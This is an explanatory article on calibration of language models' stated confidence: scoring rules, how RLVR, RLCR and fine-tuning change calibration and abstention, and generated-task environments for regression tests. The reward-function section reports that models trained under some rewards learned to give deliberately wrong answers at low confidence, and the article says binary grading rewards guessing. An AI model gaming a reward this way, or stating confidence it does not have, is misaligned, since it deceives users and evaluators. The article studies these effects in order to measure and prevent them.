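# Calibration environments as a lasting regression test for language models

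## What calibration is and what a regression test for it checks

A user can ask a language model how likely its answer is to be right, and the number it gives is its stated confidence. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of a thousand answers that a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about 800 are right. People act on these numbers, for instance by passing low-confidence answers to a human expert, so it matters if a change to the model makes its calibration worse. A regression test for calibration, rerun after every change, checks whether that has happened.

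Stated confidence is one part of a model's epistemic behaviour, meaning how it handles what it knows and does not know. Other parts include hedging, revising an answer and abstention (declining to answer because the model is not sure enough), and one can change without the others. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models the same questions in three formats: a confidence from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer scored one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored nothing, so answering had a better expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical replies, yet they passed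 on 26.8% of those same questions when allowed to. The highest rank correlation between any two formats was 0.247, where 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order. The largest of these models has only 7 billion parameters, and bigger ones may be more consistent across formats. Still, a tester has to keep the wording of the request fixed, and cannot infer a result about abstention from a result about stated confidence.

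*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that stated confidence stayed level on three question sets as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Confidence should stay level, because the penalty does not change the chance of being right. The penalty should instead affect whether the model abstains.

### Why the behaviour is called learned

When a language model says it is 90% confident, it produces that number the same way it produces any other text. Nothing in its design makes such answers right nine times in ten, so any match between stated confidence and accuracy comes from training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or on human ratings, so that it follows instructions and answers the way they want. In reinforcement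 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Any of these stages can shift the confidence a model states, either as a side effect or because the developer intended it, as with rewards for calibration.

An early study, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), found that fine-tuning on human feedback generally worsened the calibration of the probabilities that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model assigned internally to its answers. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, though, the confidence that the model wrote out was typically better calibrated than its underlying probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling, and often had about half the error. Those models have since been superseded, but the distinction between a probability inside the network and a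 number in the text still matters because most users see only the text.

The confidence that models state in their text seems to be habitual. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on the usual scale of 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated exactly 95 on 42.1% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of them. Dai and Wang interpret each model's most common value as a default output rather than a judgement about the particular question.

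### The Brier score and expected calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence $c$ that it states, the probability that an answer stated at $c$ is right equals $c$. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) stress in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that this probability is always relative to some population of questions, a detail most definitions leave out, and that a system can be calibrated on one population and miscalibrated on another. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

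The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, and $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The algebra is short. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected score is

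$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and the model can do nothing about $p(1-p)$ by changing what it states, so the best it can do is state $c = p$.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy directly. The tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share right, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

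$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that stated confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. Tian and colleagues describe a version that squares these differences, so two figures both called ECE may not be comparable.

A model can have an ECE of zero and still state confidences that don't help a user decide which answers to check. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence on every answer, all its answers fall into one group, where confidence matches accuracy. Ferrer and Ramos show that the general case, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the average, is perfectly calibrated.

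Real models can come close to stating the same average confidence on every question. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with how often ten sampled answers to the same question agreed, using 842 questions, of which 28% were answered correctly. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068) but the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Stating the average every time would have given a Brier score of 0.202, so stated confidence improved on that baseline by about 0.031 and agreement by about 0.056. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average. After calibration, it never went above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set.

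ECE's other weakness is that it depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a model states 82% on half its answers and is right on 88% of them, and states 88% on the other half and is right on 82%. With ten groups of equal width, all the answers fall in the group between 80% and 90%, the two errors cancel, and ECE is zero. With twenty groups, the halves separate and the same answers give an ECE of 0.06. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten groups of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten groups holding equal numbers of answers. Models that mostly state a few round numbers are especially affected, because a small shift in a boundary can move many answers to another group.

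Comparisons of ECE depend less on the grouping rule than single values do. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computes ECE for one model under five grouping rules and gets values from 0.133 to 0.156, but two methods of correcting the model's confidences lower the error under every rule, and their ranking stays the same. This supports using ECE to compare versions in a regression test, provided the test uses one rule throughout. The support is weaker for small differences, because the better method roughly halved the error, whereas an increase of 0.01 or 0.02 would be no larger than the variation between rules.

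### Lost skill and lost calibration

The Brier score doesn't require grouping predictions, which is why *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports it next to ECE. The same paper warns that the score mixes accuracy with calibration, which is the central difficulty for a regression test.

A model states 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. Nine answers in ten score $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and one in ten scores $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so its Brier score is 0.09. After an update, the model still states 90% on everything but is right only 80% of the time, and its Brier score rises to 0.17. By the formula above, the new score is $(0.9-0.8)^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.01 + 0.16$, while the old score was $0 + 0.09$. Lost calibration therefore accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.08 rise. The other 0.07 comes from the less skilled model's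 mix of right and wrong answers, which is harder to predict.

The split also works for models that state many different confidence values. Murphy published it for weather forecasts in 1973, and Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* derives it with almost no algebra by comparing three Brier scores. The first uses the confidences as stated. The second replaces each stated value with the share of answers that were right at that value, and the resulting drop in the score is the calibration part, which forecasters call reliability. The third uses the share of all answers that were right as the confidence for every answer. This third score is the uncertainty, and subtracting the second score from it gives the resolution, which measures how well the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score therefore equals reliability minus resolution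 plus uncertainty. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) uses two terms, calibration and refinement, where refinement is uncertainty minus resolution.

The table applies the two-term version to the example and to two other updates that could follow the same reference version. The tester compares the results of later versions with those of the reference version.

| Version | Stated | Right | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement | ECE |
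|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Skill falls, confidence stays | 90% | 80% | 0.170 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.10 |
| Skill falls, confidence follows | 80% | 80% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Skill rises, confidence stays | 90% | 97% | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.07 |

Someone who tracked only the Brier score would be almost equally concerned by the two updates that lower skill, although one of them leaves calibration intact. They would also welcome the update that raises skill, although it makes the model underconfident.

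A regression test that tracks only accuracy and ECE can miss a loss of resolution. Suppose a reference version states 100% confidence on the easier half of its tasks and is always right there, and states 60% on the harder half and is right 60% of the time. After an update, it states 80% on every task. Accuracy stays at 80% and ECE stays at zero, but the user can no longer tell the safe answers from the doubtful ones. The Brier score rises from 0.12 to 0.16, entirely because of lost resolution. Calibration in the strict sense has not worsened, but the model's epistemic behaviour clearly has.

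Ferrer and Ramos would drop calibration measures from evaluation altogether. They hold that the better system is the one with the better expected score under a proper scoring rule, whatever its calibration error. A slightly miscalibrated model that separates its right answers from its wrong ones well therefore beats a calibrated model that does not. This seems right as advice on choosing between models. But they would keep calibration measures only for diagnosing a fault so that somebody can fix it, and a regression test is used for exactly that. Telling miscalibration from lost skill matters because the repairs differ. If a model states 90% and is right 80% of the time, a user can correct it by reading its 90% as 80%, but no such relabelling restores lost skill.

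### What changes when a regression test meets a language model

Software engineers keep a set of checks, each with a known result, and rerun some or all of them after every change to a program. If a function returned 42 for some input last week and returns 41 today, the check fails, and someone looks for the change that caused it.

Applications that rely on a language model need something similar, because providers can replace the model behind a service without telling anyone. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied how such replacements affected the detection of toxic comments across five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong over the updates. When an update raised overall accuracy, it still made at least one correct prediction wrong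 87.9% of the time, so a test that checked single answers would count most improvements as failures. Ma and colleagues therefore propose testing averages over meaningful subsets of the data, each with a threshold for how far the average may move.

The argument against single answers is even stronger for calibration, because a calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90% confidence answers wrong. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in their definition in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*. A single answer is only right or wrong, so accuracy has to be averaged over a group before it can be compared with confidence. These averages are subject to chance, so two runs of an unchanged model on different tasks will give different scores. Runs on identical tasks may also differ, because models choose their words partly at random and, as Ma and colleagues note, can vary even at the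 setting that should remove the randomness. The test therefore needs a tolerance rather than an exact match, and using more tasks allows a narrower tolerance.

Only the model should change between runs. The prompt, the confidence scale, the grouping rule and the way of marking answers must stay the same. In the toxicity study, one unannounced update cut accuracy by 9.6 points under one prompt and raised it under another, so a tester who changes the prompt and the model together can't tell which of them changed the score. Each kind of task also needs its own check, because overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another in the overall score. The test compares a model only with its reference version, so a badly calibrated model passes if it is no worse than that version.

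### Three ways to supply the questions

People disagree about what should stay the same when a check is rerun. Advocates of fixed question sets give every version of the model the same list of questions with known answers. Advocates of generated tasks keep the kind and difficulty of task the same but make new tasks for each run. They use a generator, which is a program that produces tasks from a seed (a number that determines which tasks come out), and a verifier, which is a program that decides whether an answer is right without a human or AI judge. A generator, a verifier and a rule for scoring stated confidence together make up a calibration environment. Advocates of forecasting ask about events that have not happened yet and score the stated probabilities once the outcomes are known.

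Advocates of fixed question lists, task generators and forecasting questions disagree first about contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A published list can leak into that data, but the outcome of next month's election cannot. A generator produces unseen tasks, though a developer can still train a model on tasks of the same kind. The camps also disagree about how small a loss of calibration each method can detect. Reusing identical questions removes one source of chance, a generator can supply thousands of tasks on demand, and forecasts can be scored only as events happen. Calibration is defined over a population of questions, and the hardest disagreement is about how well each method's questions represent the ones people actually ask. A model may give well-calibrated probabilities on arithmetic puzzles with exact answers and still be overconfident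 about a medical question or a contract.

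## How calibration is taught to a model and how later training undoes it

Training can make a model's stated confidence well calibrated, but later training can undo this. Basic reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so nothing in the training keeps that confidence accurate.

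### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is unsure should always guess, because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. In the paper's example, two models have the same knowledge, but Model A says that it does not know whenever it is unsure, while Model B guesses. Model B scores higher, although it makes false statements and Model A makes none. Most of the benchmarks that developers use to compare models mark answers this way, so a developer who optimises for those scores ends up with a model closer to Model B.

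A guess with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing gives a higher average score however small $p$ is. This holds even for a stranger's birthday, where the chance is about 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The example illustrates guessing but cannot show that grading caused it.

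Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers. The examiner picks a threshold $t$ and gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the probability $p$ of being right is above $t$. The test by Ghosh and colleagues in which a wrong answer lost two points corresponds to $t = 2/3$. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the mainstream benchmarks because, they argue, adding a few tests for false statements would not be enough while all the other tests still reward guessing.

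This argument explains a loss of abstention better than a loss of calibration. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the model earns $p$ on average whether it states 5% or 100%, so the reward does not push stated confidence in either direction. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the probabilities inside the network should rise, because a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single right response. They conclude that every best solution has this form. But a model that spreads its probability over several right responses earns just as much, so their proof supports only the weaker claim that one best solution has this form. Overconfidence is therefore a possible but not a necessary result of this training, and its size can only be determined by measurement.

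### A reward that includes stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put stated confidence into the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer and a confidence $q$, and subtracts the Brier score from the point for correctness:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

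$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$, so the model gets its highest expected score by stating the true chance. That score is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 20% chance, stating those chances gives expected scores of 0.49 and 0.04. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0, which is never more than the expected score of an honest attempt.

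Not every proper scoring rule has this property. Suppose the reward uses the logarithmic score instead, so that a right answer earns $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-q)$. With honest confidence the expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ this comes to $0.5 - 0.69$, or about $-0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns $\ln 1 = 0$, so a model with an even chance of being right scores better by answering wrongly on purpose. The same is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving the logarithmic term less weight narrows this range but does not eliminate it, because for small enough $p$ the expected penalty is always larger than the expected reward for correctness. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded scoring rule, in which penalties have a limit.

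Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the general conditions. They let a right answer at confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one earn $g(c)$, where $f$ and $g$ can be any smooth functions. The expected reward is $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. For honesty to be the best policy, its slope must be zero at $c = p$, which gives the first condition:

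$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c}$$

The second condition is that this ratio is never positive, so that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. The third is that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. This ensures that the expected reward for honest answers never falls as $p$ grows, because that reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. Under the second condition this difference never shrinks as confidence grows, so it is enough to check that it isn't negative at the lowest confidence.

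RLCR barely passes this check, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier term has weight $k$, a right answer at zero confidence earns $1-k$, so any weight above 1 fails. The logarithmic reward fails because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. The Brier score alone, with no point for correctness, also fails, because a right answer at zero confidence earns $-1$ and a wrong one earns 0. The plain right-or-wrong reward passes in a weak sense, as a deliberate error never earns more than a right answer, but the reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states.

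The third condition has practical consequences. Tan and colleagues report that on ordinary datasets, models trained with rewards that fail their conditions learned to answer some questions wrongly at low confidence, while rewards that meet the conditions were resistant to this. Damani and colleagues had also tried vulnerable rewards but did not demonstrate the problem in practice.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to Kalai's exam, which penalizes wrong answers. In their construction, the model takes the exam at every threshold $t$ at once, and stating a confidence $c$ means answering wherever the threshold is below $c$ and abstaining elsewhere. A weighted sum of the scores meets all three conditions. With the weight $2(1-t)$, the sum is exactly the RLCR reward, so RLCR can be read as a penalty for guessing that covers all thresholds, with more weight on the lenient ones.

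### What RLCR achieved and what it cost

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. Before training, the model had an ECE of 0.53. They trained one copy with RLVR and another with RLCR. The RLVR copy answered 63.0% of test questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.37, while the RLCR copy answered 62.1% correctly and had an ECE of 0.03. When they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, the ECE was 0.26 after RLVR and 0.10 after RLCR, and the two methods gave almost the same accuracy.

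Most of the gain came from the reward, not the prompt. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip that analysis. A second model, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, did nearly as well on familiar questions, with an ECE of 0.07. However, this approach requires training and running two large models. On six other datasets RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, so the taught calibration carried over only in part.

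Other researchers have found that RLCR lowers accuracy somewhat. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics and tested them on similar problems. RLCR was less accurate than RLVR by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Ma, Wen and colleagues measured a drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME24, a set of only 30 competition problems, but the average drop across their five mathematics tests was 0.9 points when both models had to state a confidence.

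The derivation above identifies the best policy but does not guarantee that training finds it, so a loss of accuracy does not contradict it. Ma, Wen and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that when a model is overconfident, adjustments that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. The reward in RLCR may also contribute, because it gives little incentive to improve on very hard problems. An honest answer has an expected reward of $p^2$, so raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075, against 0.05 under RLVR. This weak incentive would fit the drop in accuracy on AIME24 and the lack of one on the easier MATH-500, but nobody has tested this explanation in these experiments.

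Ma, Wen and colleagues propose rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately, applying each reward to its own part of the text. Their method reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, against 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Tan and colleagues object that the confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. It penalises the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, so a model that is right 70% of the time scores best by stating 100%. The method reduces this incentive by including the share of right answers over several attempts in the target, which may be why it calibrates well in practice.

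### Stated confidence after RLVR

The table compares models before and after RLVR with the plain reward, using the confidence they state in their text. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Like resolution, it measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

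| Study | Model and training data | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Same subject | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| | | Other subjects | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Same subject | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| | | Other subjects | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
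| Ma, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Same subject | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Same subject | 55.6% → 66.6% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| | | Other subjects | 51.4% → 47.2% | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Same subject | 41.2% → 56.9% | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| | | Other subjects | 43.5% → 47.6% | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
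| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | Same subject | 33.2% → 59.5% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.61 → 0.51 |
| | | Other subjects | 46.0% → 40.5% | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.52 |

On the subject used for training, ECE fell every time, probably because accuracy rose rather than because calibration improved. After RLVR on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model was wrong on 37.0% of questions, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with that error rate that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly the same scores. Given the starting model's accuracy and ECE, its average confidence cannot have been above about 93%. Training thus seems to have raised confidence to 100%, and ECE fell anyway because accuracy rose by 23 points.

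On other subjects accuracy rose much less or even fell, and ECE increased in all five comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.14. The largest increase was in Qwen3-8B, and its four-point fall in accuracy explains less than a third of that increase. A tester who tracked only ECE on mathematics would have passed every model trained on mathematics. Tracking AUROC would have revealed a problem in all of them except Lee and Lee's Qwen3-8B. Ma, Wen and colleagues got the opposite result for Qwen3-8B with different training problems and a partly different set of tests, so the effect on AUROC may depend on these choices.

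The most quoted figure for this kind of loss needs some care. Ma, Wen and colleagues found that the average confidence of Qwen3-8B on AIME24 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during RLVR. They also report that overconfidence, measured by counting only the gaps where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These overconfidence values match their results for the model's internal probabilities. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363, again while accuracy rose.

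All these models also started out badly calibrated, with ECEs between 0.34 and 0.63. None of the three studies took a model that had learned to state calibrated confidence and then trained it further with a right-or-wrong reward, which is the case a regression test most needs to catch. Their results show that RLVR does not produce calibration and often worsens it on other subjects. They suggest, but do not establish, that RLVR would erase calibration taught earlier.

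RLVR may also be blamed for losses that begin earlier in training. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted how many factual questions a model left unanswered at successive stages of training. Qwen2.5-14B left 1,136 unanswered at first, 102 after fine-tuning on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and 103 after reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the number fell from 2,492 to 76 and then to 63. On questions that all the compared models attempted, the smaller model's ECE rose from 0.598 to 0.692 with fine-tuning and then barely changed. Nearly all the damage occurred during fine-tuning, before the models were rewarded for right answers. Tu and colleagues say that such costs are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR. Testers therefore have reason to rerun the calibration test after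 each stage of training, not only after reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on their own documents. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors and then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the Brier score of the model's stated confidence by 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1. But accuracy also fell by 13.9 percentage points, and that fall alone would raise the Brier score by 0.11 for a model that stated 90% confidence on every question before and after fine-tuning.

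The paper's own method, FINCH, gives clearer evidence of damage to stated confidence, although its figure is smaller. FINCH adjusts the model in smaller steps when the model predicts the training text badly, which is when changes are most likely to disturb older abilities. The model learned the new facts roughly as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by only 2.6 points, but its Brier score rose by 9.1 points. If the model had always stated 90% confidence, the lower accuracy would explain about two of those points. On four general benchmarks, the same model averaged 0.1 points above the original, so rerunning only those benchmarks would not have revealed the damage.

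The methods that protected calibration better in this experiment did so because the model learned less. One method, which ignores the hardest parts of the training text, limited the rise in the Brier score to 1.9 points, but the model's accuracy on the new facts rose only from 53.5% before any training to 53.8%.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can eliminate abstention entirely. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, taught Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B two sets of invented facts and one set of news from the first half of 2025. Both models had abstained appropriately on unfamiliar questions before this training. The researchers then asked questions that neither model could know the answer to, and human judges decided whether each reply admitted not knowing. After ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters, the share of replies that admitted it was 0.000 for both models on all three sets of facts.

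One of their examples asks whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The correct answer is Pope Francis. The original Llama model, which had finished training before then, replied that it was not aware of any such announcement. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died. A version fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters, answered Ringo Starr.

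Shen and colleagues prevented most of this loss with SEAT, which freezes a large share of the parameters (80% in the best setting). It also takes each training question, replaces the person or thing it asks about with an invented one, and penalises the model being trained for responding differently from the original model. With both measures, 95% to 100% of replies admitted ignorance. The models still learned the new facts and kept answering questions whose answers they knew. These results suggest that a test of epistemic behaviour should include some questions the model ought to decline. They do not establish that SEAT would preserve calibration, because abstention and stated confidence can change independently.

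### What is known about larger models

The losses described so far come from open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, mostly 8 billion or fewer. Tu and colleagues, however, compared the one much larger pair in these studies, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and found better calibration in R1, which had undergone extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning. R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for V3. On the questions both attempted, R1 had higher accuracy (34.6% against 27.5%) and a lower ECE (0.317 against 0.496), though an ECE of 0.317 is still poor. Less abstention therefore need not come with worse calibration, and results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

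The best-known evidence from a frontier model comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's calibration after pretraining and again after the later training that made it an assistant. The pretrained model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy, and the later training made the match visibly worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce both plots.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should give good calibration of this kind. Pretraining penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. If the model gave too much total probability to the texts it considers likely, scaling all those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so a well-trained model should have little such error left. The argument and the GPT-4 plots both cover probabilities inside the network, not confidence written out in words, which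 can be better or worse calibrated.

Dai and Wang's figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro indicate that more recent frontier models are overconfident in what they write, but measurements of a finished model cannot show which stage of training caused the overconfidence. Identifying the stage would require comparing the same model before and after it, and developers of closed models generally release only the finished version. Outsiders can still compare successive released versions, including those a provider has changed without announcement.

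## The case for generated tasks with exact answers

Comparing successive releases of a model requires a test that will still work several releases later. Once a fixed list of questions has leaked into training data, a model's right answers and its confidence in them may come from memory. The main argument for generated tasks is that, for most kinds of task, a generator can keep making new questions almost indefinitely. For example, there are about $8 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose two eight-digit numbers to multiply.

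Supporters also argue that generated tasks can be marked more reliably. A program that multiplies two whole numbers can check a model's answer without error, and it will give the same verdict in ten years. Free-text answers have to be judged by a person or another language model, and judges make mistakes. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time, but a judge gives the wrong verdict on 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 86% of the answers, so the calibrated model looks overconfident by four percentage points. If the judge is a language model and an update halves its error rate, it accepts 88%. Measured calibration then improves by two points, although the model under test has not changed.

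The tester also keeps the generator and the verifier, so a provider who replaces the model can't change the test along with it. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) describes a collection of generators for problems in logic, planning, grammar and algebra. Lacombe and colleagues note that anyone can rebuild the prompts from stored data and mark the answers again at any time. They also call such tasks immune to contamination. This is true of individual questions if there are enough of them, but a model can still be trained on the same kind of task.

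### Building an environment for multiplication

Multiplying large numbers is a good example because the answer is exact and the difficulty is easy to adjust. The tester chooses a seed, say 4071, and a difficulty setting, here a three-digit number times a four-digit number. A standard routine turns the seed into a long sequence of numbers that looks random but is the same whenever the seed is 4071. The generator uses this sequence to pick 483 and 7,296, then stores their product, 3,523,968. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds grid puzzles in much the same way, with one program that uses a seed to produce the puzzle and a second that works out the answer.

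In the prompt, the tester gives the model the two numbers and asks for two labelled lines, one with the product and one with the probability, from 0 to 100, that the product is right. The prompt also specifies whether the model may write out its working, because that affects accuracy. The tester has to switch off calculators and other tools, because with a tool the test would measure the model's confidence in a calculator. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations.

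Next, a parser extracts the two numbers from the reply. It must handle small variations, such as the commas some models put in long numbers, and replies with no usable confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore reports the share of replies with a readable confidence separately, and excludes any prompt version from its averages if that share is below 80%.

Ignoring unreadable replies can hide a regression. Suppose a model is right on 700 of 1,000 tasks and states 80% confidence on all of them, so it is overconfident by ten points. After an update, it gives the same answers but omits its confidence on half of the 300 it gets wrong. Of the 850 remaining replies, 82% are right, so the model now looks slightly underconfident.

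The verifier multiplies 483 by 7,296 again and accepts the model's answer only if it matches exactly. Bolton and colleagues found that when a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, got a product wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average, so a person skimming the answers could easily accept many of the wrong ones.

Finally, the environment scores the model's confidence. If the model stated 80%, it gets a Brier score of 0.04 for the correct answer, 3,523,968, and 0.64 for the wrong answer, 3,523,868. The tester averages these scores over all tasks at one difficulty setting, then separates the calibration component of the average from the rest.

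### CalibratedMath, an early example

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced CalibratedMath, an environment of this kind built for OpenAI's GPT-3. Its 21 arithmetic tasks include addition, multiplication, rounding and remainders, and the researchers divided them further by the number of digits. Some problems, such as naming any prime number below 208, have several right answers, so the program has to check that the answer has the required property instead of comparing it with one stored number.

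Lin and colleagues used the generators to teach calibration as well as to test it. They measured GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions from each group of addition and subtraction tasks, then fine-tuned the model to state that accuracy as its confidence on every question in the group. This labels some questions poorly. For example, an easy question in a hard group, such as 10 × 10 among two-digit multiplications, gets too low a confidence.

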